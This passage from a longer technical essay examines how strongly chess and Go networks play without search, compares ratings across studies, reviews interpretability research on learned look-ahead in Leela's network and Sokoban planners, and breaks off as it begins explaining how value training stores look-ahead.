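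Giraffe used these predictions to decide which lines to search further, and gained about 20 rating points. It always searched when it played. In 1999, Smith considered a successful chess program without search inconceivable, but later networks, with far more training than Giraffe's, play strong chess without it.

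## How strong are chess and Go networks that do not search?

In Go, where full-width search had failed, DeepMind tested in 2017 how well its program AlphaGo Zero played without search. The program had taught itself by playing 29 million games over 40 days. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it at 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, and at 3,055 when the same network played the move it considered most probable, without searching.

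Search therefore added 2,130 Elo points, but the bare network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched, ran on 176 graphics processors, and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the Elo formula, the bare network should win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan and 2% against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. The programs had only five seconds per move, much less than in the matches against people, so these ratings don't show that the bare network would have beaten Fan Hui. They suggest, however, that it was far better than the strong amateurs whom Go programs could not surpass a few years earlier.

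DeepMind's first result in chess came from reducing search rather than eliminating it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million per move, while Stockfish searched 70 million a second, or 4.2 billion per move. Deep Blue had searched nearly 5,000 times as many positions per move as AlphaZero.

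AlphaZero and Stockfish had equal time in the match but not equal computing power, since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's special-purpose chips and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads. The match was therefore not a clean comparison of the two kinds of search. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, which suggests that search still mattered. The result undermined the belief that chess requires alpha-beta search through as many positions as possible.

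### How DeepMind's chess network picks a move

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that DeepMind later trained to play without a search tree. The researchers started with 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess site. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position, and the researchers converted its scores into winning percentages. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

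The largest network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million weights. It takes in a position, written as 77 characters, and one candidate move, and predicts the winning percentage Stockfish would give the move. The prediction is a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%. The program averages the ranges, weighted by these probabilities, to get a single score. It scores every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest score.

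Suppose the network gives a capture a 90% probability of working, which would leave a 60% chance of winning, and a 10% probability of losing a piece, which would leave only a 10% chance. The capture then scores 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55%, so the program plays a quiet move that scores 57% instead. A similar average in backgammon reflects the dice, but chess has no randomness, so this one reflects only the network's uncertainty about whether the capture works. A program that searched could check by looking at the opponent's replies.

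As chess programmers count plies, this is a one-ply program, like the first version of TD-Gammon, because it scores each legal move once and never examines a reply. The only difference is that TD-Gammon's network receives the position after the move, while DeepMind's receives the position before the move and has to compute the move's effect. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that scores the resulting positions, as TD-Gammon does. When trained on equal amounts of data, the two versions were equally strong.

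DeepMind's chess network has about 10,000 times as many weights as TD-Gammon 1.0. It learned from the scores of a strong searching program, while TD-Gammon learned from games it played against itself. The chess network's training therefore relied heavily on search, although the network doesn't search when it chooses a move.

The network could not have learned to play well just by memorising positions. It found the complete solution to 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. Many of the puzzles require several moves. The network solves these one move at a time, scoring the legal moves again after each reply.

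### What a small search adds

Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in a tournament of 22,000 games. They ran AlphaZero and Leela in three ways: playing the policy network's top-ranked move, scoring every legal move with the value network, and searching with 400 simulations.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1,777 |
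| AlphaZero, value network | 1 ply | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2,292 |
| Leela, value network | 1 ply | 2,418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 1 ply | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 |

The transformer finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores. It also finished below Leela's value network, which had learned from self-play. AlphaZero and Leela each finished 440 to 480 points higher with 400 simulations than when they scored every legal move once, even though 400 positions is a tiny search for a chess program.

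Avoiding search didn't save the transformer much time either. It took 57 milliseconds to choose a move on one of Google's chips, about half the 116 milliseconds Leela took for its 400 simulations, and Leela was 559 points stronger. Leela's policy network alone was much faster, at about 4 milliseconds, because it evaluates the position only once.

### The measurements of 2026

Better network designs have since made searchless play stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that represents each of the board's 64 squares separately and can learn how pieces move between them. DeepMind's network instead treats the board as a line of text, which puts opposite corners as far apart as possible even though a bishop can cross between them in one move.

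Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, a network with 191 million weights, on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. They fixed DeepMind's network at its old rating of 2,299 and rated the others relative to it. Leela-CF reached 2,374 with its policy alone and 2,466 when it scored every legal move. An older Leela network of about the same size reached 2,096 and 2,168, respectively. The margins of error are 36 to 40 points, so Leela-CF's 167-point lead over DeepMind's network when scoring every move is solid, but the 75-point lead of its policy is less certain. The policy needs only one evaluation per move and uses less than a fiftieth of the computation of DeepMind's network.

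A second study, *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), tested DeepMind's networks against a different opponent. It presents a chess network that follows written instructions about style, such as a request to trade queens early. To compare it with other programs, Badanin had each one play 1,000 games against Stockfish 17.1, limited to a nominal rating of 2,000. DeepMind's networks were rated 2,403 (9 million weights), 2,505 (270 million) and 2,584 (136 million). Badanin's own networks, which had learned mostly by predicting human players' moves, were rated between about 1,790 and 1,900.

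The same study includes a small language model, ChessLFM, that plays both with and without search. A depth-3 search raised its rating from 1,687 to 2,001 but increased its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) covers the widest range of search budgets. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. Its network has only 6.3 million weights. Braun then measured the program's strength against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of positions per move.

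| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling, compared with about 141 per doubling between 100 and 1,000 searches. Fritz and Houdini showed similar shrinking gains, although they used alpha-beta search and a conventional evaluation function.

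The individual gains are less certain than the trend. Each rating comes from 100 games against the version of Stockfish that gave the closest match. Braun also played a second version at each budget, and the two results at 100 searches differ by 128 points. With the other set of opponents, the gain from the last step would be 179 points instead of 137. The larger searches also examined up to 16 lines in parallel, which can make a search less efficient, so the table shows the program's gains in practice, not the effect of more search alone.

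Search also didn't make up for a much weaker network. Braun trained a version with about a thirteenth as many weights, and even with 100,000 searches per move it reached only 2,873, which is lower than the full network reached with 1,000 searches.

### Why the ratings cannot go on one scale

These figures cannot be compared to find how much each program gains from search, as the ratings of DeepMind's 270-million-weight network show.

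| Opponents | Rating of the same network |
|---|---|
| People on Lichess, blitz | 2,895 |
| Programs on Lichess, blitz | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 17.1 limited to 2,000 | 2,505 |
| All opponents in Badanin's study | 2,418 |

Each rating applies only within its own pool of players, and the studies set their rating scales differently. Monroe and colleagues used DeepMind's figure of 2,299, Badanin used Stockfish's nominal 2,000, and Braun read the ratings of Stockfish 13 from a published chart.

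The rating scales differ in the distances between players as well as in their starting points, so adding or subtracting a constant does not convert one to another. DeepMind's largest network was 274 points ahead of its smallest in the company's own tournament, 255 ahead in the Chessformer study, and only 102 ahead in Badanin's games against Stockfish. In Badanin's games, the middle network, with 136 million weights, was stronger than the largest, although it was weaker in the other two studies.

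Part of the trouble is that when a match is one-sided, a small change in the score changes the rating a lot. Against a 2,000-rated opponent, a score of 94.8% corresponds to a rating of 2,505, and 96.6% corresponds to 2,584. Winning fewer than two extra points per 100 games therefore raises the rating by 79.

Ratings also depend on playing style. The limited version of Stockfish mixes deliberate mistakes into strong play, and some programs exploit these mistakes better than others. One of Badanin's networks was rated 1,890 against it and a network called Otter was rated 2,021, yet Badanin's won 56% of the points when the two played each other. One rating per network can't represent such results. When Badanin fitted ratings to all 64,746 games in the study, DeepMind's networks dropped by 82 to 153 points and Badanin's own rose by more than 100.

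Ratings can be compared safely only between versions of one program in the same study. In such comparisons, search added 2,130 rating points to AlphaGo Zero and 1,593 to Braun's program, while 400 simulations added 566 to Leela's policy network. Even these gains depend on the game and the opponents, because the many draws in strong chess reduce the differences in rating.

### What a blitz rating says about grandmasters

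DeepMind's network earned a rating of 2,895 in 174 games against people on Lichess, which is the main evidence that a network can play at grandmaster level without search. The rating shows that the network could beat most people at fast chess without searching, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network would do against grandmasters in classical games.

One reason is that blitz players have only a few minutes for the whole game, so a person has little time to check a line. The network needs 57 milliseconds per move and plays no better with an hour, so only the person would benefit from the extra time in classical chess. Grandmasters in Chabris and Hearst's data blundered about a third more often in rapid games than in classical ones, and blitz is faster than rapid.

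Lichess ratings are also not directly comparable to international ratings, so 2,895 doesn't place the network above Kasparov, whose international rating peaked at 2,851. The average rating of grandmasters on Lichess doesn't show how the network would score against them either, because it may have earned its rating mostly against weaker players. In one published example, its opponent was rated 2,145. A player rated 2,895 should score almost 99% against such an opponent, so a few accidental losses or draws would change the rating a lot.

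Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the 596-point difference between the network's ratings against people and against programs. People usually resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to make a mistake. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the ratings of the two groups may have diverged. Programs also punish tactical mistakes that people miss.

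Strong players who analysed the games for DeepMind gave some support to the last explanation. They found that the network plays aggressively, often gives up material for long-term pressure, and tends to choose moves that set difficult problems even when they aren't quite correct. In one game it sacrificed a piece unsoundly, but its human opponent missed the precise moves needed to gain an advantage and blundered six moves later. A grandmaster with two hours on the clock would find more of these refutations, but we can't tell from blitz games how many more.

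People would probably also do better against DeepMind's network after playing it repeatedly. Human opponents found the gaps in Deep Thought's knowledge over a long match, and DeepMind's network is more vulnerable to this because it always plays the same move in the same position. The researchers added a little randomness to its choices during the first five moves, partly to stop opponents from replaying a game they had won.

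### How far behind the full engines are

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 on the computer chess rating list of 19 April 2026. Leela-CF's rating of 2,466 without search is on a different scale, so the difference of nearly 1,200 points between it and Stockfish's rating does not reliably measure the gap in strength.

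A better estimate uses the two studies that share DeepMind's network as a reference. It puts Leela-CF, when it evaluates every legal move, about 470 points behind Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position, so Leela-CF should score around 6% against it. The estimate is approximate because the two tournaments had different players. The gap to today's best engines at tournament speed must be larger, since Stockfish has improved since version 16 and plays better with more time. It is safe to say that this gap is more than 500 points, and 1,000 would not be surprising.

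Much of this gap comes from search, as Leela-CF's results show. Replacing an older network with Leela-CF raised the full Leela engine's rating by more than 100 points, and engines with this kind of network have won several online tournaments ahead of Stockfish. Without search, Leela-CF is weaker than Leela was in 2024 with 400 simulations, again allowing for the difference between tournaments.

### Where play without search fails

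Most of the transformer's losses to other programs came from a single tactical mistake. In one published game, its bishop captured a pawn on the edge of the board. White then advanced another pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to attack it. White took the bishop on the next move. The bishop is lost on the fourth ply, a depth that Chess 4.0 or Belle would have reached easily. The network judged positions far better than those programs did, but without search it had to recognise the trap from the position before the capture.

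Long forced sequences may be difficult for a related reason. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. Each move is obvious, so a person can read a ladder one step at a time, but a network without search has to judge the result from stones that may be on the far side of the board. Beginners learn ladders early, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, after more sophisticated ideas. But AlphaGo Zero did search during training, so this isn't direct evidence about searchless play.

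Another weakness of DeepMind's chess network has more to do with how the researchers set it up. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input includes only the current position, not the earlier ones. The program therefore checks whether a move would cause a third repetition and, if so, scores that move at 50%. This check doesn't help it avoid a repetition that is still several moves away.

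The second problem appears when the network is winning easily. The researchers gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, whether it took two moves or twenty. Their conversion formula also puts any advantage of more than about 13 pawns in the highest of the 128 ranges. The network therefore rates all such moves nearly the same, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and never finish the game. One of the smaller networks chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, with no guarantee that it would stick to that plan.

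To prevent this, the program ran Stockfish when the five best moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also rated them as winning, the program played the one that Stockfish ranked highest. The 2,895 rating therefore includes a little search, though only in positions where the network was already winning. A network that learned the distance to checkmate might not need Stockfish for this.

Networks that do not search play worse in unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. DeepMind's smallest network had a Lichess rating of 2,054 in ordinary blitz but only 1,539 in Chess960, playing mainly against programs in both. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the exact drop in strength is uncertain.

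Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this more systematically. They trained a network of the same size to predict the best move directly, after removing every position from its training data where a side had extra pieces from pawn promotion or two bishops on the same colour of square. They also let it choose illegal moves, to see whether it had learned the rules.

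| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Extra pieces, such as a third queen | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network usually followed the rules even on boards unlike any it had seen, but the quality of its moves fell sharply. Part of the fall comes from judging moves by whether they match Stockfish's. A different move isn't always a mistake, since a starting position has many reasonable moves and a player with three queens often has many ways to win. Puzzles are a fairer test because only one move is good, and the network did nearly as well on puzzles with extra pieces (55% completely solved) as on ordinary ones (59%).

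The result in the last row is harder to excuse because those boards gave White up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king. In full games of Chess960 and Horde (a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king), Mészáros and colleagues found their network weaker than programs that search, although the gap was smaller when the network played Lichess users.

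## Do networks that play without search look ahead internally?

A network that plays chess without a search tree still does a lot of computation before choosing a move. Most research on whether such networks look ahead examines a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, in which each layer works on the results of the one before. Within those layers, the network could represent a future move, compute what it leads to and use the result to choose its present move, which is called learned look-ahead. The layers could instead hold many tactical patterns that point directly to good moves. Both methods could produce the same moves, so the strength of searchless networks doesn't show which one they use.

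We also can't tell from Leela's training whether its network looks ahead. The training rewarded the network for predicting which moves the program would rank highest when it searched, and a network might predict the result of a search without carrying one out. Researchers have therefore had to examine the network's computation.

### Three ways to look inside

Leela's network keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them in every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. Each head gives a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and a large weight means that a lot of information passes between those two. The network scores a move using only the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

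*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its methods with a puzzle. Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7, and White has a rook on d4. White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black must take the knight with the pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The solution is three plies long. Jenner and colleagues call every ply a "move", so their "3rd move" is White's second turn.

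The square h4 is empty when the network chooses its move, but activations there should affect the choice if the network has taken into account the rook's later move to that square. They shouldn't matter much if it plays the knight move only because checks near the king are often good.

Probing tests whether the network's activations contain information about the rook's move. Researchers train a very simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the third ply from the activations on many puzzles, then test it on new ones. If the probe picks out h4 in this puzzle, the activations contain that information. But the network might not use it, and a powerful probe might work out the move itself. As a check, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

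Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network twice, once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered position. In the altered version of this puzzle, a piece on h6 would block the rook's check, so the sacrifice just loses a knight. They copy the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and let the network finish. If replacing the activations at h4 makes the network abandon the knight move, its choice depended on the original activations there.

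Ablation disables part of the network. Setting one weight in an attention head to zero stops that head from passing information from h4 to g6. If the network then gives the knight move to g6 a lower probability, it was using information from h4, where the rook would move later, to judge that move.

### Three plies ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They kept only those that Leela's network (109 million weights) solved and a much smaller network (390,000 weights) did not. They also required the opponent's first reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was a single main line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. They chose the altered positions similarly, using changes that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the small network's.

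In the knight puzzle, patching has the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 near the end. Averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. Patching the third-ply square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

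One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third-ply square back to the first-ply square. Zeroing the attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and removing this one did more damage than removing the other 4,095 in the same head together.

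Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, they took the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

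The probe predicted the third ply's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela's network uses information about a move three plies deep in these puzzles. How often it does so in ordinary play is much less clear. The puzzles make up only 2.5% of the original set, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, as in the knight sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

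### Five and seven plies, and a choice of lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to later moves. Cruz also counts moves in plies, so "seven moves ahead" means the player's fourth turn. The study reused the earlier puzzles for up to five plies and added 2,200 puzzles with solutions of exactly seven plies.

The results depended heavily on where the pieces landed. Patching the fifth-ply square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth-ply move captured the piece that had just moved, but hardly any when the player's fifth-ply move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Cruz found the same difference two plies earlier in the line. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth-ply square to the first-ply square, so the network seems to reuse some of its components to look different distances ahead.

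The evidence for looking seven plies ahead is weak. Patching the seventh-ply square had a small effect, and the probe for that square was only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz describes seven plies as near the limit of what the network can do. Five plies is a safer figure, though it applies only to some kinds of puzzle.

The probes could also predict the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's. In one group of puzzles, the opponent's fourth-ply move was harder to predict than the player's fifth. The puzzle selection made only the opponent's first reply predictable, so the opponent may have had several reasonable fourth-ply moves that all allowed the same fifth. The network could therefore still be working through the line one ply at a time.

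To test whether the network takes more than one line into account, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where its choice was divided between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only 609 met all the conditions. Patching the third-ply square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as would be expected if the third-ply move counted in favour of the first move in its own line. The effects were small, though, and the groups Cruz plotted had between 36 and 111 puzzles. In half or more of the puzzles, the network also noticeably favoured one of the two moves before patching.

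### Solutions that disappear

Attention head L12H12 sometimes concentrates on the squares of a winning line that the network then doesn't play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such failures by reading a move choice from every layer. They fed each layer's activations into the part of the network that scores moves, skipping the layers in between.

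The move choices improve in later layers, but not steadily. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 993 after the sixth layer and only 1,082 after the eleventh, then rose to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 with the full network. In many puzzles, a middle layer found the correct solution but the final layer did not keep it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also checked that the network could finish the line once it had the right first move. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two, which take three plies.

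A middle layer can find a correct move by accident, because early layers tend to favour captures and checks, which make up most of the solutions to these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third-ply square again had an unusually large effect, and the probe predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. In one mate in two, zeroing the special weight in L12H12 reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

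Look-ahead apparently contributed to the solution in these puzzles, but it wasn't the only thing supporting it. Zeroing that weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move ranked first just before the final layer. In the rest, the move stayed first.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68% of cases. To test this, they shifted the activations in one late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its overall success rate from 88.6% to about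 92%. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So the change does more than uncover solutions the network had already found, and some of the recovered puzzles may simply reward a more aggressive style. Still, the training objective can't be why the network drops these moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits.

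### Tracing a newer network

These experiments start with squares or heads that might take part in look-ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to break down the whole computation of BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained simplified replacements for each layer that describe its work with thousands of features, only 30 of which are active on any square. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". The researchers then mapped what led to the final move by removing features one at a time and recording the effect on later features and on the move itself.

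For the knight puzzle, the map includes the black pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features at h4 representing the rook's attack. Information from h4 then reaches g6 in a late layer. This agrees with the earlier account of an older network, and Lin and colleagues found it without choosing h4 in advance.

In their most detailed example, BT4 fails to choose a checkmate in one move. White can mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. The cause is White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Removing that pawn raises the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and deleting only the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. The network's output also depends on relevant defenders. Making it treat h7 as if a black rook defended it reduces the probability of the mate to 9.3%.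 But a one-ply search that recognised checkmate would play the move wherever the g2 pawn stood.

Lin and colleagues also measured BT4's success on mate puzzles. For these puzzles, they count moves in the usual chess way, so a mate in n takes n moves by the winner, or 2n − 1 plies in total.

| Puzzle | Length in plies | Puzzles tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 99.6% |
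| Mate in 2 | 3 | 20,000 | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 20,000 | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 20,000 | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 5,000 | 70.7% |

BT4 could have achieved this result without looking nine plies ahead most of the time. Lin and colleagues don't say whether a correct answer means the first move or the whole line. If it means the whole line, BT4 could find the moves one at a time, as DeepMind's network did in its puzzles. A network that found each move 93% of the time would complete about 70% of five-move solutions. If only the first move counts, BT4 may often play it because it is a promising check, without having represented the checkmate at the end.

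### Patterns or search?

Stored patterns could explain much of this evidence. Suppose the network has learned that a knight check on g6 is strong when a pawn must capture the knight and a rook can reach the open h-file. To recognise this pattern, it has to detect that the rook can reach h4 and that nothing on the file is in the way. The activations at h4 would then matter, a head would have to carry information from h4 to g6, and a probe could read the rook's move. However, a stored pattern works only in positions similar to those in training, while a general method of looking ahead should also work in unfamiliar ones.

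Some of Cruz's results favour pattern recognition as the explanation. The network relies on different heads for different arrangements of squares, and one head, L12H12, matters most when the line ends in checkmate. Cruz also composed puzzles in which two different first moves each force mate in two, because the Lichess collection had none. The network sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple puzzles. Mészáros and colleagues found that another network's move quality fell sharply on boards with many knights and rooks, which also suggests a dependence on familiar positions.

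Indirect evidence comes from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised that rating from 700 to 2500 and disabled each attention head in turn. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. This shift didn't clearly grow with the length of a mate, though it might be expected to if the extra skill came from following lines further. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The type of tactic mattered more than its length, since the shift was 0.51 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen. Layers don't correspond to plies, however, and a network trained to imitate people may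 not work like Leela.

Other findings are harder to explain as memorised combinations. The piece-movement heads apply the same rule all over the board, and L12H12 connects the first move to both the third and the fifth ply. The network seems most likely to combine general components that trace how pieces could move with learned patterns that determine which continuations get attention. None of the Leela studies controlled the network's training data, so they don't show how far this would carry over to a new combination.

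There is much less evidence that the network compares many lines and allows for the opponent's best reply to each, as a search does. Cruz's two-line puzzles give a first sign that it compares lines. Lin and colleagues found that BT4's top two moves usually depend on largely separate sets of features, with an average overlap of 7%, but a network that scored each move by recognizing patterns would probably show this too. Selective look-ahead would also explain how DeepMind's searchless network could find a long forced mate and still lose a bishop to a four-ply trap. A checkmating line consists of forcing moves, while the trap began with a quiet pawn move that a full-width search would have examined automatically.

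### Plans in other networks

The clearest evidence of planning without an explicit search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained a network to play by rewarding success, without giving it the rules or a search procedure. It runs three layers three times before each step and keeps its activations from one step to the next, whereas Leela's network starts from scratch in every position.

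Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and let them influence its actions. Their probes used the network's activations to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and in which direction, and did far better than probes given the board itself. The predicted directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and in one example the network dropped a blocked route and built a longer one. Altering the plans changed the network's actions.

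Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels of activations, each with one value per grid square. Most channels mark the squares along planned paths, with several channels for each direction of movement. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another route can replace it. Preventing the 59 path channels from carrying over information from earlier steps cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

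This looks much more like a general procedure than anything found in Leela so far. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle after researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that the network's plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. That figure isn't comparable with 50 plies of chess, because many of the steps are only walking and no opponent interferes. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a two-layer Sokoban network starts with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but catches up within a few steps, and the two solve almost the same share of puzzles. A chess network that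 handles each position separately can't make up for having fewer layers this way.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but at least one has chosen a rhyme in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the next line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they also inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a different line leading up to that word. Earlier researchers had partly decoded later tokens from a model's activations, but as Jenner and colleagues point out, that work didn't focus on whether this information affects the token being written. The rhyme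 experiment shows that a word the model has yet to write can affect its choice of earlier words, about one line of verse ahead.

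## Can more training replace search during play?

A program can work out the consequences of its moves during the game, or it can do much of that work beforehand and store the results in a network. Training is done once, and choosing a move then takes one evaluation, or one for each legal move, while a searching program has to repeat the work for every position it meets. But training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up, and a search only has to examine the consequences of the position on the board.

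### How a value stores look-ahead

Suppose a win is worth +1, and White can either play a safe move that leads to a position worth +0.2 or sacrifice a knight. After the sacrifice, Black has one legal reply, White gives another check, Black again has one legal reply, and White gives checkmate, which makes five plies in total. At first, the program values all four positions between the sacrifice and the checkmate at −0.5, because White is behind in material.

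In each round of training, the program goes through every position, finds the best move for the side to play, and sets the position's value to that of the position the move leads to. It always uses the values from the previous round.

| Position | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the sacrifice | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| After Black's first reply | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
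| After White's second check | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| After Black's second reply | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A program that searches one ply still plays the safe move after three rounds, but plays the sacrifice after the fourth, because the value of the next position then reflects the four plies that follow it. If the program stores a separate value for each position, a one-ply search after k rounds chooses the same move as a search of k + 1 plies with the original values.

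Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the update for both players as one formula. They score each position s from the viewpoint of the side to move:

new V(s) = max over moves a of [R(s,a) − old V(position after a)].

R is the result if the move ends the game and zero otherwise. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moved. If no game can last more than h plies, h rounds give the exact value of every position.

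Chess has far too many positions for a program to visit them all in training, so it trains a network on a sample. Correcting the value of one position also changes the values of similar ones. This lets the program estimate the values of positions it never visited, but it causes errors when two positions look alike and a sacrifice works in only one of them. TD-Gammon learned from one-ply updates of this kind, and Strehl later used a version that averages over all the dice rolls.

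### The AlphaZero loop

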